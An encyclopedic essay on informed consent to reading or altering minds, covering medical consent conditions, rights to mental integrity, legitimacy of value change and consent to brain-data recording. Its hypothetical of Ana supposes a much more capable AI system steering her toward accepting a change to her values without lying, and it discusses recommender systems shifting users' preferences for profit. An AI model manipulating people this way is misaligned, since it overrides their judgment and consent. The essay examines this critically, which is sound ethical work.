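# Consent to having one's mind read or altered by another party

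## What consent does, and what can be changed in a mind

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives freely, after learning and understanding what matters about an act. Doctors ask for it before operating, and researchers ask for it before enrolling someone in a trial. Consent raises harder problems when another party, such as a doctor, a company, a state or an AI system, proposes to record a person's brain activity or to change how that person thinks or what they care about. Some of this is ordinary medicine. Electrodes on the scalp record brain activity, stimulants sharpen attention, and antidepressants lift mood. A party that could rewrite someone's concerns to order is still hypothetical. Most of the careful thinking about consent comes from medicine, so this section begins with surgery.

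### Consent as a power

A surgeon may open a patient's abdomen because the patient has agreed to it. Without that agreement, the same act would be a grave assault. Consent is what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change what others owe you simply by deciding to. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of lending a car to a friend. When the owner agrees, the friend no longer has an obligation to leave the car alone, because the owner has waived the right behind that obligation. If nobody could give such permission for surgery, patients could stay healthy only by having their surgeons wrong them. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares this power to magic, since a mere nod can remove a barrier to what others may do.

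Renzo points out that taking a car with the owner's consent may still be wrong all things considered, if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car. Consent cancels a duty that others owed to the person consenting, but not their other duties. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes accounts on which consent removes the obligation itself from accounts on which it only blocks a later complaint about something that may remain a serious wrong. On either view, a patient's consent does not settle whether the surgeon ought to operate.

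Consent also covers an act only as the person consenting understands it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (Nir Eyal, revised 2025), a man who lets a physician touch his testicles for a cancer exam has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Likewise, someone who agrees to "something for the stress" may have agreed to much less than the party offering it intends.

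Philosophers disagree about whether consent is purely mental or requires some outward expression. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him, but silently decides to let him take it. Renzo thinks this is consent, but a defective kind, because full consent also requires the other party to be sensitive to what the person has decided. The dispute hardly matters in a hospital, because the surgeon has to ask. It would matter more if the other party could read a decision from the person's brain before the person said anything.

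### The Nuremberg principle and the five conditions

In 1914 Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in *Schloendorff v. Society of the New York Hospital*, that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to his own body. The line became a standard reference for informed consent, although *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), which draws on newly discovered records, questions the usual reading of the case. Cardozo was writing about bodies, and he did not specify there how much the patient has to know.

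*The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War, gives a fuller statement. Its first principle makes the voluntary consent of human subjects in experiments "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity and be free to choose, without force, fraud, deceit, duress or "over-reaching", a word that the text does not explain but which suggests a stronger party pressing its advantage. The subject must also know and comprehend enough to reach an "understanding and enlightened decision", so the experimenter must explain beforehand the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and hazards, and any effects on the subject's "health or person". Whoever runs the experiment must personally check the quality of the consent and cannot delegate that duty. A later principle lets the subject end the experiment if continuing seems impossible.

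Medical ethics has since settled on five conditions. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, thought there might be more agreement on these than on anything else in the literature. For an operation, they come to this:

1. Capacity: the patient is able to make the decision.
2. Disclosure: the surgeon tells her what the operation involves.
3. Understanding: she grasps what she has heard.
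4. Voluntariness: she decides without others controlling her.
5. Authorization: she gives the surgeon permission to go ahead.

Faden and Beauchamp report this list but don't accept it as a definition. A physician who already knows everything relevant about an operation she needs can give informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. They blame malpractice law for the emphasis on disclosure. On their own definition, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes a professional to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The five conditions are still a useful checklist if one knows the problems with each one.

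Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone with manic depression may lack it during an acute manic phase and have it a month later. Capacity comes in degrees, but a hospital has to set a threshold, because it must either treat the patient's answer as final or have someone else decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that nearly all theorists look for: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning. Some theorists add an ability to value, or authenticity (roughly, that the choice be truly the person's own). The entry also describes Agnieszka Jaworska's argument that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things after they have lost the understanding and reasoning that a treatment decision requires. So a person can have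 values without capacity. It is less clear whether someone can have full capacity while something has gone wrong with her values, and testing the four standard abilities would not settle the question.

Disclosure and understanding are closely related, but one can occur without the other. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) describes a physician who fails to mention that removing a patient's prostate will leave him sterile. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form. Dougherty argues that his consent is invalid because it results from the physician's failure to put him in a good position to decide. How much a physician must disclose depends on the legal standard. Eyal sets out three: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a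 good life.

People do not always understand what they are told. Many research participants do not understand that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial aims to produce knowledge and not necessarily to help them recover. Dougherty observes that if valid consent requires full understanding, then malpractice is widespread. Some philosophers avoid that conclusion by requiring only that the patient understand a basic description of the act and that the doctor take reasonable steps to explain the rest. Experiences that nobody can understand in advance, however good the explanation, raise separate difficulties.

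On voluntariness, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish coercion, manipulation and persuasion. They give the most space to manipulation, which can act on a person's options, information or psychology. Threats clearly invalidate consent, as when an officer in one of Dougherty's cases threatens an innocent protester with prison unless the protester joins a research study. In another of his cases, which is closer to mind alteration, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes the patient think less clearly and worry less about risk. The patient then agrees to an operation that the same physician proposes. The consent is invalid because the physician had already altered the patient's mind in a way that weakened the capacity on which consent depends.

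Authorization is the condition of consent that people most easily overlook. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) describes a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians said that informed consent had anything to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most appeared to think it meant explaining things to the patient. But a patient can listen, understand and go along without authorizing anything. Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. To authorize something is to give someone else one's own authority to act and to accept some responsibility for what follows.

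The legal standard for consent is often lower than the moral one. Under a North Carolina statute that Faden and Beauchamp cite, a signed form can count as valid consent even if the patient understood nothing, so long as a reasonable person would have understood. A party offering to read or alter someone's mind could therefore have legally valid consent that is not morally valid. The law can also reject consent that meets every moral test. In their example, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin. Her decision is fully autonomous, but it has no legal effect because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one.

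### Four things another party may do to a mind

The least invasive thing another party can do to a person's mind is record it. Recording need not change how she thinks or feels, though it may let others learn things she would have kept to herself. A second kind of act changes an ability, such as memory or attention, and so affects how well she can pursue her goals. A third changes her mood, and so how her life feels from day to day.

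The fourth changes a value, which is something a person cares about for its own sake and judges options by. A smoker's craving for a cigarette, by contrast, is a passing want, and she may wish she never had it. Her concern to see her children grow up is a value, and she judges the craving by it.

The boundaries between these kinds of act are rough. A mood that lifts for a year may change what someone cares about, and a person whose memory improves may discover ambitions she never had. A recording can also show the party making the offer what to alter next. Even so, an act meant to change someone's values raises a difficulty that the other kinds raise only by accident.

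Suppose a pianist is deciding whether to have an operation that would relieve the pain in her hand but reduce her dexterity somewhat. The surgeon knows the odds, but she has to use her own values to decide how much the dexterity is worth, because that depends on what playing means to her. Afterwards she can use the same values to judge the result, and to complain if it disappoints her. If the operation would instead end the pain by removing her concern with playing, she would have to decide using a value that the operation would remove. If it succeeded, she would not miss what she had lost, but she would have been equally free of regret if the surgeon had removed some other concern.

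A procedure that changes what a person wants or feels weakens two ordinary safeguards. The first is the patient's later judgment of the treatment. Eyal raises the prospect of patients refusing treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. That prediction would carry some weight for a knee operation, but much less for a treatment that itself produces the gladness. The second safeguard is the freedom to stop, which *The Nuremberg Code* gives to every experimental subject. The procedure may remove a subject's wish to stop even though she remains formally free to do so.

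People's values change all the time without anyone's intervention, and people sometimes set out to change them. A man who cares too much about status may want to care less because he sees what it does to his friendships. He can judge the change by his concern for his friends, which it would leave in place. A change is harder to judge when it affects more of the values a person would use to assess it. The usual conditions of consent take little account of this. Faden and Beauchamp ask whether an autonomous act requires authenticity, which they discuss as a person's reflective acceptance of her own motives, but their definition of informed consent does not include it. The omission does little harm in a hospital where nobody can edit a patient's values.

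### Ana's case

An invented case shows how the conditions apply outside that setting. Ana gave up a job she liked so that she could look after her ailing father. She resents looking after him and still wants a working life of her own. An AI system far more capable than her offers to remove the resentment and make her content with caring for him, by acting on her brain rather than by persuading her. Nobody threatens her, and she can say no.

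The offer could change more than Ana's mood, because she resents the caring for keeping her from a working life she values. The system could dull her resentment and leave her wish for a working life alone, or it could remove the wish. "Content with caring" describes both outcomes, but the case is harder if she loses the wish.

Ana would probably pass a standard test of capacity, because she can state a choice, follow an explanation, see that it applies to her and reason about it. But exhaustion may have narrowed what she can take seriously, and a decision about one's own values may require an ability that the test doesn't measure.

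It is unclear what the system would have to disclose to Ana. No profession has a custom for such offers, and a standard based on what Ana would find pertinent must specify whether it means Ana before or after the change, since the loss of her ambition matters a great deal to her now and might not interest her afterwards. It is also doubtful whether she would understand the offer, because she may follow every sentence of the explanation and still not know what it would be like to have stopped wanting a career.

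Ana's consent may not be voluntary, because the system asking for it is so much more capable than she is. It might steer her towards yes without lying, and she might have no way to notice. Her circumstances also put pressure on her, since refusing means going on as she is. It is also not entirely clear what she would be authorizing, because a general request to be content leaves the system to choose which of her concerns to alter. And if she agrees mainly because the system clearly knows more than she does, she may be more like the child in the principal's office than someone giving permission.

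## Which ways of changing a mind need consent

The AI system in Ana's case offered to act on her brain, but it could have talked to her instead. Suppose it had pointed out that her father probably has two years left, that her old employer often rehires people who took time away, and that much of her anger should be directed at a brother who never helps. That conversation might have left Ana less resentful, and few people would think the system needed her permission to start it. Friends, teachers, advertisers and novelists change other people's minds every day without asking. If every such change required consent, nobody could ask for consent, since the request puts a thought in someone's head.

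Some ways of changing a mind clearly require consent. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, compares two ways of making a person believe that rain is coming. One is to stimulate the neural circuits behind the belief with an electric current. The other is to tell her, truthfully, that the weather service has forecast rain. Douglas thinks that the current interferes with her mind and that the forecast merely influences it. He places deception, threats, rhetorical tricks, framing and suggestive association in a large grey area between the two, and he has no clear intuitions about them.

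### The route into the mind

In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel tried to draw the line according to how an influence reaches the brain. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) quotes their definition. An indirect intervention is a stimulus that a person takes in through the senses, even without noticing it, and then processes psychologically. All conscious communication is indirect. A spoken sentence, for example, changes the brain through what the listener hears in it. A direct intervention reaches the brain by some other path, as a drug does through the bloodstream or a magnetic field does through the skull.

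The route an influence takes is supposed to matter because it affects how much control a person has. Someone who hears a claim can question it, compare it with what she already knows and decide what to make of it. She has less control over a stimulus she doesn't notice, and least over a drug or an electric current, which affects her whatever she thinks of it. This control is modest because, as Ligthart notes, people don't select their thoughts and can't believe something just by wanting to. But they usually have a chance to examine an influence and resist it.

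An argument needs no permission in advance because it changes a belief only if the listener finds some merit in it. Her own assessment therefore gives her much of the control that consent gives people in other cases. In Dougherty's example, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative, which works whether or not the patient sees any reason to be calm.

The philosopher Neil Levy had already challenged this way of drawing the line in 2007. He argued that people think with things outside their heads, such as notebooks and phones. Under his parity principle, if those things are part of the mind, tampering with them is on a par with tampering with the brain, other things being equal. Levy also has a weaker version for people who doubt that a notebook can be part of a mind. In that version, any reason to worry about changing someone's brain is an equal reason to worry about changing her surroundings,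 wherever it applies to both. So a critic of mood drugs can't object to them merely because they are drugs. She has to name some harm or loss of freedom they cause, and then check whether a news feed or a shopping centre causes it too. If the mind does extend beyond the head, Douglas would rather accept that tearing a page out of someone's diary can infringe the same right as altering her brain chemistry than give up the right.

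We can test both ideas on a drug in the coffee, a subliminal image, a good argument and a tear-jerking film. The coffee case comes from *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg 2021). A well-meaning barista secretly adds a mild, short-acting antidepressant to the morning coffee of a regular customer who seems down, and it lifts his mood for a few hours. The customer tastes the coffee, but the drug doesn't work through anything he perceives, so the intervention is direct. Levy could agree that the barista wronged the customer by acting secretly and giving him no chance to refuse or to understand why he feels better. The same complaint would then apply to a café that secretly used sounds or smells to lift his mood.

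A subliminal image enters through the eyes, so it is indirect on Bublitz and Merkel's definition, although the viewer has hardly more control over it than the customer has over the drug. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which researchers subliminally exposed students to a drink brand and then gave them a hypothetical choice between 7-Up and Nestea. Thirsty students were more likely to choose the brand they had been shown, unless the researchers had warned them about such messages. The warning gave them back some control without changing how the image reached them, which favours Levy's view. The students who were influenced already wanted a drink and were choosing between soft drinks, so the experiment gives little reason to fear that subliminal images could change anyone's values.

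A good argument can change someone far more than either of these, even leading her to leave her church and lose half her family over it. Yet hardly anyone thinks that whoever made the argument needed her consent much more than the barista needed his customer's, so the size of the effect can't be all that matters. Levy's principle fits this case, because a listener uses her judgment when she hears an argument but not when a drug acts on her. But her judgment protects her less if the speaker is much better at arguing than she is at weighing arguments, which will matter when the speaker is an advanced AI system.

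The film is harder to classify. Its audience perceives it consciously, but swelling music and a close-up of a dying dog can make someone cry even if she thinks the story is rubbish. She has no complaint, mainly because she bought a ticket and knew roughly what to expect. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point to film classification as a familiar way of warning people, so that they can avoid films likely to produce certain reactions in them. If a charity showed her the same film without warning, just before asking for a donation, she might fairly feel manipulated, even though the film would affect her in the same way.

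Some philosophers therefore distinguish influences by whether they work through reasons, rather than by whether they act through the senses or the bloodstream. Ratoff takes a strict view in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, treating the right over one's own mind as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. This rules out drugs, surgery and subliminal messages, and also advertising and nudges that offer no reasons. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against some actions that alter a person's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. He includes subliminal imagery and even loot boxes, the random rewards that keep people playing computer games. Both views need some threshold of significance, or they would require consent even for wearing perfume on a date, which Douglas mentions in his 2024 article as a way of arousing attraction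 without supplying any reason for it.

### Rights over one's own mind

If some influences on the mind are wrong in themselves, the law may need to say so. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights in 2017, in response to new technologies for recording and stimulating the brain:

- Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use such technologies on oneself and to refuse them.
- Mental privacy is a person's claim that others not find out her mental states without permission.
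- Mental integrity, as they define it, is a claim against unauthorized and harmful manipulation of one's brain activity.
- Psychological continuity is a claim that others not alter, without permission, the mental states on which one's personality and sense of identity depend.

All four rights bear on Ana's case. If the system scanned her brain to find out what she resents, it would put her mental privacy at stake, which laws on neural data have begun to address. Removing her wish for a working life without permission would threaten her psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty covers her decision whether she accepts or refuses, and so does the right to mental self-determination that Bublitz and Merkel propose. *The various faces of vulnerability* explains that this right includes the freedom to alter one's own mind with anything from drugs to brain stimulation. A government that banned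 offers of such changes to protect Ana would limit that freedom.

The right to mental integrity matters most for alteration, but scholars disagree about how much it covers. For Ienca and Andorno, an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signalling, lacks the person's informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm. By this definition, the barista did not threaten his customer's mental integrity, because the customer was not harmed. Ligthart sees no good reason to define the right so narrowly. The European Court of Human Rights treats a cheek swab without valid consent as an infringement of bodily integrity, although a swab takes seconds and usually hurts nobody. Ligthart thinks the right to mental integrity should cover significant interferences in general, with directness and harm bearing on whether an interference can be justified.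 Douglas and Forsberg also understand mental integrity as a right against interference, harmful or not. This broader sense is better for thinking about consent, since a surgeon needs permission even for an operation that will only do good.

Douglas and Forsberg give three reasons why the law might recognize such a right. They begin with the right to bodily integrity. If an intruder injects a sleeping person with a little sterile saline, he wrongs her by violating this right as well as by trespassing in her bedroom, even if she never feels anything. Medical lawyers usually explain the need for a patient's consent in the same way, as a rule against touching people without permission. Such a rule protects the mind only when interfering with it happens to involve touching the body.

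They appeal to intuition by comparing the barista's antidepressant with a mild asthma drug that a second barista slips to a customer who looks wheezy. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, yet slipping someone the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference. It would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotize people against their will, which can be done without touching them.

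A second argument appeals to consistency. People who believe in a right to bodily integrity often base it on self-ownership, or on each person's interest in controlling her own life. Both seem to support a right over the mind at least as strongly, since a person's mind is at least as central to who she is as her body is.

The third argument, from technology, mostly answers objections. People once thought that nobody could get at the mind, so it needed no protection. Others may say that laws about the body already cover drugs and implants. Douglas and Forsberg reply with the example of a housemate, a budding neuroscientist, who notices that you have a sore leg. One evening, without telling you, she sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp to dampen the pain. She never touches you, so a right against unwanted touching gives you little ground for complaint. A further objection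 is that courts can't tell whether someone's mental state has changed. English criminal courts already have to judge this in serious cases, because "actual bodily harm" includes recognized psychiatric illness, though not mere fear, distress or panic. Better brain imaging might help with subtler changes.

Douglas and Forsberg take no position on whether these arguments succeed. The argument from consistency looks strongest to anyone who already believes in bodily integrity, but it doesn't settle how far the right extends. A right over one's own mind could still allow some outside influences, such as the smell of another person's perfume. The argument from technology removes obstacles to the right but adds little support for it.

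In his 2024 article, Douglas strengthens the appeal to intuition with a series of cases about a gloomy housemate called Lucien. In the first, you put electrodes on Lucien's head while he sleeps and lift his mood for a week without asking. This might wrong him by taking away his control over his mood, so Douglas next supposes that a tumour fixes the gloom at a level Lucien can't change. It might instead wrong him by making his mood the product of someone else's interference, so in the next version a malicious barista has already been causing the gloom with a drug. In the last case, the gloom occurs only in dreams that Lucien never remembers, and your current leaves his waking thoughts and values untouched. Douglas still thinks you wrong him, at least mildly, and more than you would with a current that had no effect on his mind. He concludes that people have a right against mental interference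 itself, over and above any right to autonomy. This conclusion depends heavily on an intuition about a very small wrong, and a reader who doesn't share it can agree with Douglas about earlier cases without accepting the conclusion.

On Douglas's account, a person can waive this right, just as a car owner waives a right by lending the car. Ana would waive hers by accepting the offer.

### How the value came to change

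A right against interference limits what other people may do to someone's mind. It offers less guidance to someone who wants to change, or whose values have already changed and who wonders whether to trust the new ones. In 2023, Nora Ammann, who works on how AI systems may shape human values, suggested a test for such cases. She calls a change of values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. The word comes from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions, so an elected government can be legitimate even if its policies are foolish.

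Ammann looks at the process of change because the result is hard to judge once the person's standards have changed too. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person determines the process themselves and can correct its course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring, but his friend adores it and he has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering substances to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video, repeatedly shows clips about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. All three have acquired the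 same value, so any moral difference between the cases must come from how they acquired it.

Daniel could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz, and the company chose the videos largely for its own profit. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and ask whether one wants to continue.

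Daniel's reason for spending weeks on jazz can't be that he values it, because he doesn't yet. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the work of acquiring a value aspiration, and says it depends on proleptic, or anticipating, reasons. A proleptic reason rests on a value that the person can't yet fully see, and of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". Daniel can already say that he trusts his friend's taste and suspects there is more to the music than he can hear. He won't be able to say what he was after until he has found it. In the meantime, he knows his reason is incomplete, and he can test it as he goes. If a month of listening weakened his suspicion, he would have grounds to give up.

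Ana could aspire in the same way if she had an inkling that looking after her father might be a good life. A change to her brain would make her content without the months in which she might discover she was wrong.

One objection to Ammann is that some good changes can't safely be stopped halfway. A person might want such a change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, yet it would still do badly on course correction. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. She would refuse to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless it worked through a process that each person could be said to have determined. She thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse. She also treats her account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. One gap in the account is that the ability to correct course is worth little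 to someone who no longer wants to, such as Elsa, who may be free to leave the cult every morning but may no longer think of doing so.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Another approach depends on what the person thinks of the change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that people have meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. For example, someone may have racist reactions and wish she didn't. People also care how their preferences form, which the paper treats separately. Daniel might want to love jazz but object to being hypnotised into loving it. On this view, subliminal techniques are wrong because they prevent a person from correctly understanding why she wants what she wants.

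Ashton and Franklin apply the idea to recommender systems. A person can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, as with a guilty pleasure, or dislike something and wish she liked it. One of the pair dislikes mushrooms but feels he is missing out, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste. Other researchers had proposed penalizing systems for causing "unnatural" shifts in taste, meaning shifts that random recommendations would not have produced. Ashton and Franklin reply that no analysis of causes can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, because the difference depends on what the user wants for herself. They suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should tell her and ask first, which would have let Finley decide whether to become a jazz obsessive before the videos began.

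Meta-preferences also raise a problem for the common justification that a person would agree to an intervention if she were calm, informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that this assumes she wants her calm and informed self to decide. Some people believe they are most themselves when swept away. A system would need evidence of how much authority Ana gives to reflection before telling her that she would accept its offer "on reflection".

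This account has problems too. A weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically beat a strong preference, as Franklin and colleagues admit. A man who loves football and vaguely wishes he cared less about it has not authorized anyone to make him care less. Many people also have no meta-preference about the thing in question, as Finley had none about jazz. Most seriously, someone could change the meta-preferences first. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might do this and then change everything else with the user's approval. Elsa probably loves that she loves jazz, and her approval would count for something if she had reached it the way Daniel came to love the music. A test based on meta-preferences therefore still needs something like Ammann's criterion to decide which meta-preferences to trust.

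### Antidepressants and upbringing

An antidepressant acts directly on the brain, and the patient doesn't weigh each effect as it arrives. It may also change what she cares about. Douglas supposes that a less gloomy Lucien might want to see his friends again, take up a hobby and reset his career, and he counts these desires among the values and desires that guide a person's choices. Lucien is hypothetical, so his case doesn't show how often this happens to real patients, but many of them hope for this kind of change.

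If a patient has agreed to take an antidepressant, its directness can't be a reason against it. A depressed woman who has stopped caring about her friends may badly want to care again, and the drug serves that meta-preference. She can also correct course to some extent by telling her doctor what has changed, adjusting the dose or coming off the drug, although coming off can be hard. Each pill bypasses her reasoning, but she uses her reasoning to decide whether to keep taking them. Ammann's criterion gives a sensible answer here only if we apply it to the whole treatment, since no single dose would pass it.

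A drug that changes someone's mood can also lead to changes in their values. In Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short piece about his book, Douglas imagines slipping a mood-lifting drug into your coffee. You feel less gloomy, and over the following days, partly as a result, you develop a passion for model trains. He isn't sure whether the new passion makes the wrong any greater. Now suppose a patient took the drug willingly to improve her mood, without knowing that she would develop this passion. She would still have come to it through ordinary life, with her judgment working and every chance to find the hobby dull, so her consent to the better mood seems to be enough. It would not be enough if the drug produced the passion directly, and an honest doctor would have to ask for her consent to that change too. Ana's offer could be of either kind, since the system might lift her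 mood and leave her to think again about her job, or it might make her content with caring without any rethinking on her part.

Upbringing is a harder case, because no child consents to it. Parents give a small child a language, perhaps a religion, and views about honesty and strangers. The child has few meta-preferences they could consult, and those came largely from her parents. They also can't compare her with an uninfluenced version of herself, since neglect would shape her too. Ammann says she wants to test her account on parenting and education, and self-determination can't apply to a two-year-old as it does to Daniel.

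A better test is whether the child will later be able to correct course. Parents who teach a girl to value hard work can also teach her to argue with them, and at twenty she may decide that they overdid it. A school that gave her the same value and made her unable to question it would be doing to her roughly what the cult did to Elsa. The test applies to how parents use authority they already have, and it doesn't depend on consent. A party offering to change an adult's mind can't use this test, because adults have meta-preferences and can be asked.

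### Influence that nobody can avoid

All these tests assume that influencing someone's values needs justification. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is backwards. Writing about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, they argue that what people want is never fixed. People have momentary urges, practical goals, commitments about who they are, and abstract values, and these can conflict. Choosing something can make a person value it more. The wording of a question can also affect what people prefer. They look more favorably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. A system that talks to someone every day will shape what she wants, whatever its designers intend.

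Kanwal and Tran add that people sometimes have a duty to shape each other's preferences. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and democracies expect schools to teach fairness and tolerance. Doctors treat addiction partly as a disorder of wanting. Kanwal and Tran write that in such cases intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency.

They therefore propose five limits on influence. A system should avoid setting a person's urges and values against each other. It should also lead to a course of events she endorses afterwards, limit how far it shifts her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it's unclear what she wants.

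The limit on how far a system may move someone can be stated exactly, using the distance at each moment between the preferences she is expected to have under the system's influence and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The distances must add up to no more than a set budget, and none may exceed a second, smaller limit. If Finley's interest in jazz would have stayed at 2 on a ten-point scale, but a recommender pushes it to 3, then 5, then 8 in successive weeks, the distances are 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. With a budget of 12 and a limit of 4 on any single distance, the recommender stays within the budget but breaks the second limit in the third week.

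Kanwal and Tran's rule about endorsement is weaker than it looks because it relies on the preferences the person has at the end, so Elsa's case would pass. The limit on distance might rule out what the cult did to her, but it would also stop a patient tutor from changing Daniel as much at his request, unless someone chose the baseline with tutors in mind. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a moral decision, and that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also call these limits "meta-preferences". Franklin and colleagues use that term for preferences held by the person whose mind is changing, but here the designers would write the limits, which could bind a user who wanted something else.

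Kanwal and Tran's main point, that some influence is unavoidable, is hard to deny, but it doesn't remove the need for consent. A surgeon has to describe the odds somehow, and her choice of words will affect the patient. But she can give both the survival rate and the death rate, and she can refrain from secretly drugging him. Unavoidable influence doesn't excuse influence that she could easily have left out or asked about first. Most of the shaping that Kanwal and Tran defend also works by teaching, habit and better information, which leave people some room to object.

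Ana's case is a problem for the claim that shaping is sometimes owed. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist scholars who argue that unequal power, more than free choice, has shaped many people's preferences about work and care. Ana left a job she liked to look after a parent. Perhaps a lifetime of expectations made her too ready to do that, so her resentment may be healthy and a helpful system ought to strengthen it. Or perhaps she has absorbed the idea that only paid work counts, and the resentment is the distortion. Each reading would justify an intervention, one to strengthen her resentment and the other to weaken it. Whether or not anyone may impose a change for a person's own good, a system that didn't consider what Ana wants would still have to choose between those readings, and she has a better claim to make that choice than it does.

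## Consent to the recording and use of brain data

An AI system would have to find Ana's resentment in her brain before it could remove it. Recording a person's brain doesn't change what they think or care about, so consent to recording ought to be simpler than consent to being altered. People already agree to this when they buy a headband to track their sleep. These headbands use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical activity.

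The Canadian company Interaxon sells a sleep band called Muse that records brain data. A year-long investigation by the magazine *Science* found that Interaxon had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its customers' recordings without explicitly telling them (Bradbury, 2026, *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*). Adnan Jinnah of Leicester, who had used the band for several years to monitor his sleep, did not know that his recordings might be helping to build an AI system (Mediafax, *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor*).

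### What a signed form cannot cover

A person wearing a headband that records brain activity can't hold back information as she could on a questionnaire, by leaving a question blank or lying. Her brain keeps producing signals whether or not she wants to communicate anything, so she can withhold something only by taking the device off. It is also difficult for her to decide whether to share something she doesn't know about herself. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe point out that neural data often involve subconscious activity, which makes truly informed consent harder to achieve.

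For now, most consumer devices have only a few sensors, as Mediafax explains. They can pick out patterns linked to sleep or attention, but they can't directly show what someone is thinking. The maker of such a headband could not learn from its recordings that Ana resents looking after her father.

A company can keep a recording for years while the software for analysing it improves. In 2024, a decoder trained on 175 hours of EEG correctly identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases, and its accuracy rose with the amount of training data. Recognizing spoken phrases is a long way from reading silent thoughts, but as decoders improve, they may reveal more from recordings already in storage. Cathy Kipp, a Colorado legislator, told the news site Context that a company could capture someone's brainwaves today and resell them, and that in five years they might be used for a completely different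 purpose.

This differs from Dougherty's prostate case, in which the physician left out a known effect of the operation. A headband company can't disclose a conclusion that nobody yet knows how to draw. It can say that it plans to keep the recordings and that future software may find more in them. A customer may accept that risk, but it is hard to argue that she has also agreed to whatever the software eventually finds.

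Companies often answer such worries by removing names. Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training its model. Bradbury doubts this is enough, because researchers have identified individuals from EEG recordings. A University of South-Eastern Norway study also found that recordings, and the features software computes from them, can contain sensitive information specific to a patient. A privacy specialist told The Record that some neuroscientists believe neural data can be as identifiable as a fingerprint. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, also says neural data is often harder to de-identify than other health information. A fingerprint identifies only someone whose print is already on file. If the same is true of EEG, the risk of identification will grow as more companies hold recordings of the same people.

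### Recording, inference, further use and training

Suppose Ana buys a sleep headband and accepts the company's terms. She may appear to give one permission, but the company could do at least four things that each require separate permission.

Of the things another party could do to a person wearing electrodes, recording her brain activity is the one she understands most clearly, because she knows that she is wearing them and roughly when they are working.

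The company could also draw conclusions from the recording. Ana has asked it to estimate how much deep sleep she gets. If its software also estimated from the same signal that she was depressed, the company would learn something she never offered to tell it, without recording anything new. The estimate might also be wrong, and she might never find out it existed. Her permission to record doesn't settle whether anyone may look for signs of depression, just as the man in Eyal's example who agrees to a cancer exam hasn't agreed to the same touch for another purpose.

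A further use is any use of the recording or the conclusion for a purpose other than the one Ana agreed to. The company might sell her sleep data to an insurer, or another company might buy the business and its archive. Ana may trust a small headband maker with data showing a week of bad sleep and still not want an insurer to have it.

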